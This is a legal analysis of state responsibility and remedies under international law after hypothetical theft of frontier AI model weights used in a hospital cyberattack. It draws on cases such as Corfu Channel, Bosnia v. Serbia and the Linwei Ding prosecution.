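The closest case to model-weight theft that has reached a verdict is the American prosecution of Linwei Ding, who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the machines Google uses to train and run large models. The material covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists no model weights among the stolen secrets. A competitor could use these files to try to build a better computer for training models, but it would still have to train its own model.

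The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, but in August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent program until late 2023.

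The trade-secret convictions stood. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

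The result suggests that State A could convict a dishonest engineer without proving that he worked for State C. That would help State A more than State D, which wants to know who ended up with the model. If a court in the country where Ding took the files couldn't find beyond reasonable doubt, after an 11-day trial, that he meant to help a government, police in State D would probably struggle to prove State C's role from abroad.

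The case was also easier to investigate than the theft in State B would be. Ding's personal account was on Google's cloud service, so the victim's own systems held much of the evidence. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require help from a foreign justice ministry, so they are attractive when investigators cannot reach the evidence or the suspects.

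### When the suspect works for the requested state

Suppose investigators trace the theft to an officer of State C's intelligence service, and State D asks State C for his messages. Under Article 27 of the Budapest Convention, a state may refuse help that it considers likely to prejudice its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests" (*ordre public* means its basic public policy). Handing over evidence about its own spies will nearly always meet that test, so State C would rarely need another ground for refusal. It could also argue that its law authorized the officer's actions, so he committed no crime there, or that the theft was a political offense, a category that traditionally includes spying. Either argument could succeed.

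The drafters wanted states to use these grounds narrowly and with restraint. State C must consider giving partial or conditional help before it refuses, and must explain a refusal. But it can use the same security ground to refuse even the preliminary request to preserve data. If State C refuses to extradite the officer to State D only because he is its citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors if State D asks. They should treat it like any comparable offense, but they could still decide not to charge him, and State D would have little means of checking why.

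In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ enforced the duty to give reasons. Djibouti had asked for the French file on the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. The ICJ accepted that the two countries' treaty allowed France to refuse on that basis, but held that France had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons. State D could use this judgment to obtain a proper explanation from State C, but probably not the evidence.

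State B has much less reason to refuse, since it has no spy to protect. State D should therefore try to build its case from records in State B and in its own hospitals, without depending on anything from State C.

### Working as one team

Separate requests are slow when investigators keep finding they need more evidence. In a joint investigation team, police and prosecutors from several states work on the same case under a written agreement. When the team needs a search in State B, the team members from State B ask their own authorities to carry it out, and nobody has to send a formal request.

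France, Norway, the United Kingdom and Ukraine set up such a team in September 2019 to pursue a ransomware group. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, the group had attacked organizations in 71 countries. The first major raids came in October 2021, and Ukrainian police arrested the suspected ringleader in November 2023, more than four years after the team began.

A team that takes four years would be too slow to stop an attack nine days after a theft, but it could still catch the people responsible and find out whether they had sold other copies. States A, B and D would be sensible members of a team for the hospital case. State C could not be made to join, because these teams exist only by agreement.

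### Is refusing help a breach of due diligence?

A state that refuses help on a ground the treaty allows does not breach that treaty, but it may breach another duty. If the attackers are still using servers in State B, State B could perhaps keep the logs secret for security reasons, but under *Corfu Channel* it would still have to act against the servers. Under the voluntary UN norms of 2015, states should also respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

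Once the attack is over, any obligation on State D to help must rest on a duty to investigate past crimes. The classic authority for such a duty is the Janes claim. In 1918 a dismissed worker shot Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico. The police heard about it within minutes but were slow to organize a pursuit, and the killer was never punished. In 1925 a claims commission set up by the United States and Mexico ordered Mexico to pay $12,000. The commission held Mexico responsible for its own failure to pursue and punish the killer, and rejected the idea that this failure had made it an accomplice to the murder.

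The Janes claim protects foreigners within the state that fails to investigate, so it helps State A more than State D. The company is foreign in State B. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ confirmed that the state where a company is incorporated can normally bring a claim on its behalf. State A could therefore complain if State B's police ignored the theft, but normally only after the company had tried the remedies available in State B. If a local subsidiary owned the stolen copy, State B could reply that the victim was one of its own companies.

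The commission's reasoning about a government's own fault should apply to theft as well as murder, but its way of calculating damages is harder to apply. The commission compensated Janes's family for the grief and indignity the lack of punishment had caused them, and a company suffers neither. State A would have to show some other loss, for example that prompt police work would have caught the thieves before they sold the model.

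State D can't rely on *Janes* for patients who died at home. It might have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights if both states are parties. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), gunmen killed three people in the part of Cyprus controlled by the Cypriot government, and the suspects escaped to the north. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to cooperate, because it returned Cyprus's extradition requests without a reply. The court said it could hear the complaint against Turkey partly because the authorities in the north had opened their own investigation.

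The judgment requires states to make a genuine effort to cooperate through the treaties available to them, but it doesn't guarantee that State D will get the evidence. The resulting claim also belongs first to the victims' families. Outside Europe, State D would have to argue that State B's refusal to investigate was part of its failure to prevent harm. That argument is persuasive if the refusal lets the same gang strike again, but weak if the harm is complete and State B merely does too little to punish it, because the no-harm rule is about prevention.

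### The logs in State B

State D needs several kinds of record, and different companies are likely to hold them.

| Record | What it could show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| File-access log | Which account opened or copied the weights | The AI company |
| Login records | Where the account's user connected from | The AI company or cloud provider |
| Network traffic log | How much data left, when, and for which address | The data center operator |
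| Door records and video | Who was near the machines | The data center operator |
| Customer records | Who rented the server that received the copy | Another provider, perhaps in another country |

No common rule sets how long companies must keep logs. The Budapest Convention's drafters wrote in 2001 that some providers kept traffic data for only hours or days. Cloud companies now commonly keep certain logs for 30 or 90 days unless the customer chooses otherwise. China's Cybersecurity Law requires at least six months for network logs. In 2021 the US government told its own agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in an archive.

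Suppose the operator in State B keeps traffic logs for seven days. If State A's police send a preservation request on day 2, when the company confirms the theft, most of the last week's records still exist. If the first request comes from State D on day 10, the day after the attack begins, the operator has already deleted every record of the theft. Even a request on day 0 would save only the final third of the traffic records if the copying took three weeks.

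If the operator kept logs for 30 days, State D's request on day 10 would succeed. State B would have to preserve the data until at least day 70, and longer once the formal request arrived. If State D sent that formal request on day 30, it might receive the logs between about day 210 and day 760, since a 2014 review by the Budapest Convention's parties found that answers normally took six to 24 months. If the Second Protocol were in force and covered the operator, the traffic data should be due by day 120.

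The logs may then show that the copy went to a rented server in another country, where the operator's own log retention period has been running since day 0. Under the Budapest Convention, if State B finds while preserving traffic data that a provider in another state handled the transmission, it must quickly give State D enough information to identify that provider and the route. State D can then send the next preservation request without waiting months for the full logs.

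In the second variant, discovery may come about 20,000 hours, or roughly 27 months, after the theft. Logs kept for 30 months, as in the American rule for federal agencies, would still exist, but most commercial logs would have been deleted long before. State B could answer State D's request promptly and in good faith and still have nothing to send, because it had never required the operator to keep the records.

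## How would a claimant prove that a state knew and did too little?

State B's logs, if they survive, may record how the weights left the data center, but not what officials in State A knew. To win a claim against State A, State D would have to prove that State A knew or should have known of the risk, that it failed to take reasonable measures available to it, and that this failure contributed to the harm. Most of the evidence about State A's knowledge and conduct is in State A's own files. The evidence linking the theft to the hospitals is mostly on the attackers' computers.

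### What a state ought to have known

A state has actual knowledge of a fact when its officials know it, and constructive knowledge when they ought to have known it. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state's control of territory does not by itself prove either kind of knowledge of an unlawful act there or shift the burden of proof. State D therefore can't win just by showing that the company has its seat in State A.

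However, the judges recognized that this control often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice inferred from indirect evidence that Albania knew about the minefield that damaged two British warships. Albania had fired toward British cruisers in May 1946 and insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An officer who was acting coastal commander just before the explosions testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. The nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. Experts sent by the court tested at night whether lookouts would notice a blacked-out ship in the bay.

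Albania's behavior afterwards also counted against it. It protested to the United Nations about the British minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters, and it opened no inquiry. State D could look for similar behavior by State A. If State A learned of the theft but never asked the company how it happened, that might suggest it already knew.

Governments disagree about whether constructive knowledge is enough in cyberspace. In the statements collected by CCDCOE, Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic accept that it is, while Australia and Canada refer only to a state that is aware of the activity. The African Union's position is less clear, because it includes what a state "should have known" but then limits the duty to states that have knowledge.

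These statements mostly concern a cyber operation that is under way or about to begin. Under the no-harm rule, State D has to prove only that the other state knew of a risk, which is easier. The International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (*Bosnia v. Serbia*) illustrates the difference. Nobody proved that the Belgrade government had been told of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. The court still held that the government must have known of a serious danger, partly because a European Union negotiator had taken his concerns directly to President Slobodan Milošević.

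### Do general warnings count?

By late 2026, a government with frontier developers could hardly claim to be unaware of model theft. RAND had published its reports, Congressman Khanna had written to five companies, and developers had publicly classified their own models as dangerous.

Some of these warnings are stronger evidence than others. A RAND report proves that the information was available to anyone who looked. Khanna's letters show that a member of the legislature was worried, but in them he asks for facts about security and gives few. A developer's statement about its own model is stronger, because it concerns what was stolen and the company had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Any warning has to predate the theft, so Khanna's letters of September 30, 2026, would not prove what officials knew that August.

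Whether such warnings are enough depends on what State D says State A should have done. They probably give State A constructive knowledge that criminals and spies want frontier weights and could do serious harm with them. That supports a claim that State A should have had security rules and inspectors, since governments write rules against general dangers. To claim that State A should have made the company replace a particular shared password, State D would need to show that State A had notice of that weakness, for example from an auditor's report or an employee's complaint to the regulator.

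State A could object that this makes every government answerable for any danger a think tank has described. The objection would be fair if the warnings concerned the whole economy, but they concern a few companies that State A could easily identify. A state that knows of a risk only in general terms also has only a general duty to act. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists knowledge of the risk among the factors that affect how much diligence is required, so a state with more precise information should take more precise action.

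State D can sometimes use the general duty to establish State A's knowledge of a specific weakness. If State A should have inspected the company, and any competent inspector would have found the shared password in an afternoon, State A ought to have known about it. This argument fails if a normal inspection would have missed the weakness.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

The party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. State D can use RAND's controls and other countries' laws, which are public, to prove that reasonable measures existed. Proving that State A did not take them is harder, because State D has no access to the regulator's files.

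The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Diallo* (2010), about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled. Guinea couldn't easily prove that officials had failed to respect his procedural rights, but the judges reasoned that a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed the proper procedures. The court's *Armed Activities* judgment (2022), on what Uganda owed the Congo for its military intervention, confirms that the burden of proof can be flexible when the respondent is better placed to establish a fact. So if State D alleges that nobody inspected the company, it can fairly expect State A to produce the inspection reports.

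More serious charges require stronger proof. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities and Serbia for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had been committed and, for the failure to prevent it, "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It has never quantified either standard. Careless regulation is a much less serious charge, so State D could argue for a lower standard, although State A would cite the "clear and convincing" evidence that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal required.

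State D should avoid accusing State A of helping the thieves without very good evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, a witness said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions, but the Court found that even this did not prove collusion.

The ICJ prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it treats material prepared for the case with caution. It also pays particular attention to reliable admissions against a state's own interest. An inspector's email from before the theft, complaining that her ministry ignored her, would carry more weight than an expert report State D commissioned afterwards. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges gave no weight to the war crimes tribunal's indictments as such but treated its findings after trial as highly persuasive. By the same reasoning, State D would gain little from charges against the thieves until a court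 had tested the evidence.

### Documents State A keeps secret

State A may refuse to produce its inspection reports because they would show future thieves the company's weaknesses. That concern could be valid, and withholding the reports could also help its defence. The ICJ can ask a state for documents, but under Article 49 of its Statute it can only take "formal note" of a refusal.

Serbia gave Bosnia copies of its Supreme Defence Council's papers with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order full copies, and argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof on some points. The judges neither ordered full copies nor shifted the burden, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal. They noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions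 from the refusal, but did not say that they had drawn any. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticized its handling of the refusal in his dissent.

In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion from Britain's refusal to produce naval orders. It repeated in *Armed Activities* that it cannot presume that missing evidence would have helped the other side. State D therefore shouldn't rely on a judge to hold State A's silence against State A.

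State D's best answer is that it has nothing like the tribunal records Bosnia could use. It could also propose that court-appointed experts read the reports in private and tell the judges only whether State A knew of the weakness and what it did. If State A refused even that, its security argument would be much less convincing. State D could cite *Corfu Channel* too, where the court said that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation simply by pleading ignorance and may, up to a point, have to explain how it used the means it had of finding out.

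### Would better security have saved the patients?

To prove that State A breached a duty to prevent harm, State D may only need to show that State A neglected measures that *might* have helped. The test for compensation is much stricter, since State D must show a causal link between that failure and the deaths.

Bosnia failed at the second stage, which was to prove that Serbia's failure to act caused the losses. The International Court of Justice required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the two. It would find one only if it was sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its duty. Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb authorities, but nobody had shown that using it would have been enough. The court declared that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide but awarded no money for it.

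Some hypothetical figures show how hard this test could be for State D. Suppose that 50 percent of serious break-in attempts succeed against SL2 defenses and 5 percent against SL3, and that any method that beats SL3 also beats SL2. If thieves broke through SL2 defenses, there is a 90 percent chance that SL3 would have stopped them. Suppose there is then an 80 percent chance that the hospital attackers used this stolen copy, and a 70 percent chance that they couldn't have managed with a free model. Each of these three claims is more likely than not, but the probability that all three are true is only about 50 percent.

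The figures are invented, and a court wouldn't multiply them like this. Evidence about the actual break-in would be better than averages. If the access log records the thieves using a shared password, and the rule State A neglected would have abolished shared passwords, the first link is nearly certain. Technical measures have an advantage over the political influence in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, because encryption works without persuading the thief, whereas Serbia would have had to persuade an army.

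In *Armed Activities*, the International Court of Justice was more generous to the claimant, but mainly in two situations. One was in Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, where Uganda had to prove that its lack of vigilance had not caused a particular injury, even when independent rebels had inflicted it. Uganda cited *Bosnia v. Serbia*, but the court rejected the comparison because *Armed Activities* involved an occupation.

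State D probably couldn't shift the burden of proof by arguing that State B controls the data center as completely as Uganda controlled Ituri. State B has only ordinary control over its own territory, which did not shift the burden in *Corfu Channel*, and the patients died somewhere neither State A nor State B controlled. Outside Ituri, the Congo had to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between Uganda's wrongful acts and the damage. The court rejected its demand for compensation for 45 percent of all the damage from the war, a share supposedly based on how much of the country was under Ugandan influence.

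Still, the judges said that the causal link required may vary with the rule a state has broken and the kind of injury. They also said that a state is not excused merely because other causes contributed to the injury. State D could use both points against an argument that the thieves' crime was the only legally relevant cause.

The court was also more generous about the extent of the damage, accepting reasonable estimates without requiring the name of every victim. Suppose 400 patients normally die each week in State D's hospitals, and 480 died in the week the systems were down. Doctors may be unable to say which patients would otherwise have lived, and random variation leaves a range of roughly 40 to 120 extra deaths. A court that followed *Armed Activities* could accept an estimate within that range.

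The looser proof led to a smaller award. The Congo claimed more than $11.3 billion in compensation, and the court awarded $325 million in total, less than 3 percent of the claim, according to *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v. Uganda*. State D could expect similar leniency in proving the number of deaths, but it would first have to prove that the theft led to the attack.

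### Was it this copy?

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had to prove that its ships hit mines from the minefield it later discovered, not strays from an old one. Experts used the damage to the ships to rule out floating and magnetic mines. The International Court of Justice then found it too improbable that two other mines of the right type had been lying in a channel the navy had already swept. State D would likewise have to rule out alternatives to the stolen model, including an open model, a model distilled from the original, and the company's ordinary online service.

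Stolen weights are easiest to identify if police seize the attackers' server. Investigators can then compute a hash, a short code derived from a file, and compare it with the hash of the company's original file. A match proves that the files are identical. But the hash changes if the thief compresses the model or trains it further.

Investigators could compare the weights of the model on the attackers' server with those of the original. Training starts from random values, so two models that companies trained separately should have very different weights. If the weights were close, copying would be the obvious explanation, although a lot of further training could make the resemblance less clear.

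More often, investigators will have only the suspect model's output, such as malicious code or ransom notes. If they can question the model, they can put the same questions to the company's original and to other models, and see which model's answers are closest. Similar answers are weaker evidence than matching weights, because a model distilled from the original would also give them.

Identifying a model from text alone is harder. The developer could calculate how likely its model was to produce the text and compare that with the likelihood for other models. But a ransom note is short, different models may write similar code, and a thief can edit the text.

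The developer would have to help with either method, but it may prefer not to learn that its model killed people. A court could appoint experts to run the test on the company's premises. If State A or the company refused to allow this, they would again be withholding evidence from State D.

At best, these tests identify the model, but not which copy of it the attackers used. The file in State B is identical to the company's other copies, so a match does not rule out a second leak elsewhere. The company could make its copies distinguishable by giving each site a version with slightly different weights, though a thief might erase the differences. The company's customer records would help rule out the possibility that the attackers used its online service instead.

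State D must also show that the attackers would not have succeeded with an open model. Experts could rebuild the hospital network and attack it with the best open model available on the day of the attack. If that model failed in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and attackers can try more than 100 times. The result would be good evidence, but State A could still argue that a persistent gang would have succeeded with the open model.

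### Two evidence files

The two examples below assume that criminals stole the weights and that a court accepts that the no-harm rule covers them. State D's file might look like either one.

| What State D must prove | File likely to succeed | File likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An auditor told State A's regulator in March that contractors shared a password to the weights | RAND's reports and a legislator's letter, with nothing about this company |
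| Available measures | State A's own law banned shared passwords, and the company could have replaced this one in two weeks | RAND's list of controls for SL3 |
| Failure to act | State A produces no order, visit or letter between March and the theft in September | State A inspected the company once a year but keeps the reports secret |
| Contribution to the harm | The access log shows the thieves using that password; police seized a server with a modified copy and records of the hospital attack; the best open model failed in repeated tests | The company discovered the theft two years later, after the logs were gone; the attack code looks like a frontier model's work, but comparable models were free to download by then |

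The successful file contains no record that State A acted on the auditor's warning. State A is in a position to show that it responded, so the court would not have to presume that some hidden document helps State D. Evidence that State A ordered the company in April to replace the password, then visited to check, could defeat the claim.

The item missing from the other file is the attackers' copy of the model. If the secret inspection reports came to light and revealed appalling security, they would strengthen State D's case that State A was careless, but they wouldn't connect that carelessness to the hospitals. A seized server could, though State D would still have to show that the attackers could not have used one of the free models instead.

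## What could an injured state obtain, and where?

If State D can prove that State A broke its duty, State A owes State D a remedy, but State D may have no court in which to claim it. An international court can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and most states likely to be in State A's position have not.

### What a state in breach owes

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the Articles on State Responsibility, requires a state in breach to stop any continuing wrongful conduct and, if circumstances require, to give assurances or guarantees that the breach won't happen again. The state must also make full reparation for the injury. The forms of reparation are restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation (money) and satisfaction (acknowledging the wrong).

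| Remedy | From State A, which supervised the company badly | From State C, if it stole the model and attacked the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the breach | Enforce proper security for the weights the company still holds | End the attacks |
| Guarantees | A new law, or regular inspections | A promise that nobody can easily check |
| Restitution | Very little, since State A doesn't have the stolen copy | Unlock the hospitals' files and delete the copy |
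| Compensation | Payment for deaths, repairs and emergency care | The same |
| Satisfaction | A formal acknowledgment or apology | The same |

Restitution comes first in the Articles, but a state does not owe it where it is materially impossible. State A can't return a file it never had, and if State C promised to delete its copy, nobody could rule out other copies. Partial restitution may still be worth having. For example, if the attackers encrypted the hospitals' records, State C could hand over the decryption keys.

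A guarantee would be more useful to State D than an apology, because the company may hold newer and more dangerous models, but courts are cautious about ordering one. In *LaGrand* (2001), the United States had executed two German brothers after failing to tell them of their right to consular help. Germany asked for guarantees, and the ICJ held that an American program to inform officials of their duties was enough. In *Pulp Mills*, the court refused to order guarantees from Uruguay because it presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing a case. State D could probably get a commitment to better supervision, but it is unlikely to get an order to adopt SL4. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal did prescribe how the smelter should operate, but the two governments had asked it to.

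Compensation covers any loss that a court can value in money, including the families' grief, but it is not meant to punish. For the *Corfu Channel* mines, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain £843,947: £700,087 for the lost destroyer, £93,812 for the damaged one, and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and similar costs. Governments often agree on a sum without a court. Iraq paid the United States $27 million for the 37 sailors killed when Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, or about $730,000 each. At that rate, compensation for 80 deaths in State D would be about $58 million, before adjusting for inflation.

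If State A's only failure was not warning State D, and a warning would have made no difference, State D should expect only satisfaction. Pemmaraju notes that in *Pulp Mills* the court considered a declaration a sufficient remedy for Uruguay's procedural breach because it had found no substantive breach.

### When the hospitals were careless too

Under Article 39, a court must take account of any wilful or negligent conduct by the injured state, or by a person or entity for whom it claims, that contributed to the injury. State A could therefore argue that the hospitals' poor security contributed to the loss. Suppose the attack cost State D $100 million, and experts attribute $30 million of that to some hospitals' failure to fix a known flaw after a warning nine days before the attack. A court might award $70 million, but it could choose another figure because the Articles contain no formula.

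Poor security is not always negligence. A hospital that couldn't afford new equipment is in a different position from one that left a free software update uninstalled for a year. The carelessness must also have contributed to the injury, so the missing update is irrelevant if the stolen model exploited a flaw that nobody knew about.

The hospitals must also act reasonably after the attack. If they had good backups but took three weeks to restore their systems when three days would have been enough, State D could not recover the cost of the delay.

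### Can a state that lost nobody sue?

State D is the injured state and can claim for itself. Under Article 48, a state that suffered no special harm can also invoke State A's responsibility if State A owed the duty to the international community as a whole, or to a group of states to protect a collective interest. Such a state can demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees that it won't be repeated, and claim reparation on behalf of State D or the victims.

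In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, Myanmar argued that The Gambia could not sue over the treatment of the Rohingya because the alleged genocide had not specially affected it. In 2022 the ICJ let the case continue because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others' compliance.

The court's 2025 climate opinion is closer to State D's case, because there the court held that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to protect the climate system, including by preventing significant transboundary harm. The court reasoned that all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere. State D's hospital network is not a commons, so an outside state would have a weak case over an attack confined to it. Its case would be stronger if the stolen model could help start a pandemic, since a pandemic could reach any state.

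Article 48 gives no court jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue because the Genocide Convention lets its parties take disputes to the ICJ, but no treaty on model weights does so.

### Will State A agree to go to court?

The ICJ can hear a case if both states have made general declarations accepting its jurisdiction, if a treaty between them provides for it, or if they agree to submit a particular dispute.

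The United Kingdom's general declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, and claims made without at least six months' notice to the United Kingdom. The United States withdrew its declaration after the court decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case over the contras. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The People's Republic of China has never made a declaration, and in 1972 it rejected the one made by the government that previously held China's UN seat. If State A is the United States, China or France, State D could therefore bring a case before the court only under a treaty or with State A's agreement.

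A state can consent to be sued even after the claimant files its case. France did so when Djibouti sued it over the Borrel file, and Djibouti had no other basis for suing. But that dispute concerned one investigation. A government is less likely to consent when losing would oblige it to regulate a major industry and perhaps pay for deaths in several countries.

State D might win a judgment and still not be paid. It could ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but a permanent member can veto the resolution, as the United States did in October 1986 after losing the case Nicaragua brought against it.

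### If the thief is not in court

The ICJ may refuse to decide a case between two consenting states if it would first have to judge a third state that has not consented. This *Monetary Gold* rule arose from Britain's attempt to collect its *Corfu Channel* award.

Britain, France and the United States held gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943, and an arbitrator found that it belonged to Albania. Albania had not paid its debt to Britain, so Britain wanted the gold to go toward it. Italy claimed priority, saying that Albania had wrongfully seized an Italian-owned bank. In 1954 the ICJ declined to decide Italy's claim because it would have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania was not a party to the case. The judges said that Albania's interests "would form the very subject-matter of the decision". Britain later settled with Albania for $2 million, which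 Albania paid in 1996.

Suppose State C's intelligence service stole the weights and attacked the hospitals, and State D sues State A. If State D argues from *Corfu Channel* that State A let its territory be used for acts contrary to State D's rights, the court may first have to decide whether State C's acts violated those rights. State C has not consented to the court's jurisdiction, so the claim could fail before the court examines State A's conduct. Portugal's claim against Australia failed for this reason in *East Timor* (1995). Portugal challenged Australia's treaty with Indonesia over East Timor's seabed, but the court would have had to rule on whether Indonesia's presence in East Timor was lawful, and Indonesia was not a party.

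State D should therefore base its claim on the no-harm rule. It would need to prove that State A tolerated a serious risk and that harm followed, but not that State C broke the law. The court took a similar approach in 1992, when it let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although New Zealand and the United Kingdom had shared responsibility for administering the island. A ruling against Australia might have implications for the other two, but the court did not have to decide their responsibility first.

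State A would probably reply that State D has only reworded its complaint. But State A's best defense on the merits is that the thief was one of the world's strongest intelligence services, which SL3 could never have stopped. State A will have difficulty proving that defense if the court can't make findings about State C. The judges could avoid the problem by considering how sophisticated the break-in was without naming the thief.

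*Monetary Gold* is a much smaller obstacle if ordinary criminals stole the model, because the rule protects absent states and not private people.

### An opinion, an arbitration or a commission

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question without State A's consent. The opinion does not bind anyone, but it can settle what the law requires. The Assembly requested an opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it almost 28 months later, in July 2025.

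The court can decline a request if answering would amount to deciding a dispute without a party's consent. The Assembly should therefore ask what states must do to protect frontier weights, rather than whether State A owes State D compensation for the hospitals. Even if the court gave a favorable answer, State D would have to negotiate for compensation.

Arbitration also needs consent, but it gives State A more control. The parties can choose arbitrators who understand computer security, keep inspection reports confidential, and limit the damages in advance. State A may also agree to arbitrate because it wants a rule it can use later. Britain agreed to arbitrate the *Alabama* dispute partly because its own merchant ships would be at risk if neutral countries could supply warships to its enemies. A country with leading AI companies might likewise accept a duty to guard weights because the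 next stolen model could be used against it.

If an attack harmed thousands of people, a claims commission could decide their cases faster than a court. The UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. It made its last payment in January 2022, more than 30 years after the invasion. The Council had already declared Iraq liable, and a share of Iraqi oil revenue funded the payments. Such a commission would be much harder to set up against a permanent member of the Council or a state with no assets that others could reach.

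### Suing in a national court

The patients' families could sue State A in State D's courts, but state immunity would probably stop them. Immunity prevents one country's courts from judging another government for its public acts, and regulating companies is a public act. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany in Italian courts, and that the seriousness of the crimes did not remove that immunity.

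Many countries make an exception to state immunity when a foreign state causes death or injury on their territory, but they often require the conduct to occur there too. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a claim by an American in Maryland who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong took place abroad. In 2022, however, England's High Court let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. State A's failure to supervise the company happened entirely in State A, so the families would have a weaker argument than either man.

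The families could sue the company instead, since it has no immunity. They might have to prove negligence. A judgment from State D would be useful only if the company had assets there or State A's courts agreed to enforce it. The families could also sue in State A, although its courts may decline to hear the case and leave it to the courts of State D. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, American courts dismissed the victims' claims against Union Carbide so that they could be heard in India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

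State D probably would not have to wait for these suits before making its own claim. Victims must usually try the foreign state's courts first, but there is a recognized exception for those who had no relevant connection with that state, and these patients were in hospital in their own country.

### Acting without a court

State D does not need a tribunal's permission for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. It could expel diplomats, end voluntary aid, or stop buying State A's AI services if no trade agreement forbids that. State D can do these things even if it is wrong about the law.

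Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, so the International Law Commission attached conditions to them. State D can use them only against a state that has actually committed a wrongful act, and only to induce it to stop or make reparation. State D must first call on State A to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. State D can skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights.

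State D might, for example, suspend landing rights that a treaty obliges it to grant State A's airlines. Countermeasures should be reversible where possible, and this one is easy to reverse. They must also be commensurate with the injury, so closing all air traffic for a year over a few hours of disruption at one clinic would be excessive. State D may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or ignore diplomatic immunity, so it cannot disable State A's hospitals in return. It must end the measures once State A has complied, and suspend them if the breach has stopped and a court with binding authority is hearing the dispute.

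The greatest danger for State D is that it suspends the treaty and a tribunal later finds that State A took reasonable care. State D would then have broken the law itself. The risk is higher than in an ordinary treaty dispute because no court has yet confirmed that State A's duty exists.

State D might also want its hackers to disable the attackers' server in State B. As a countermeasure, this could be lawful only if State B had itself breached a duty to State D, such as by refusing to act after it learned what the server was doing. The gang's crime alone would not be enough. It is also unsettled how far other states may help. Article 54 lets them take "lawful measures" for State D's benefit but does not specify whether these include countermeasures.

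### Paying without fault

State D could avoid many of these arguments if somebody had to pay whether or not a state had been careless. The International Law Commission tried to provide for such cases, and its special rapporteur Julio Barbosa at first relied on strict liability for states. Pemmaraju recounts that others objected because the activities were lawful. The Commission later separated the duty to prevent harm from the question of who should bear the loss, and completed its principles on allocating loss in 2006.

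Those principles put the main burden on the operator of the hazardous activity. State A should make the company liable without proof of fault and require it to have insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the industry should contribute to a fund. If these sources are not enough, State A should ensure that additional money is available. This would help State D, which would not have to prove that State A's regulator was negligent. However, the principles are not binding and, like the Prevention Articles, cover only harm caused through physical consequences.

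States have accepted liability without fault in a few treaties. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if it took every precaution. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954* broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and cleanup, but claimed only the additional costs, C$6,041,174.70. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

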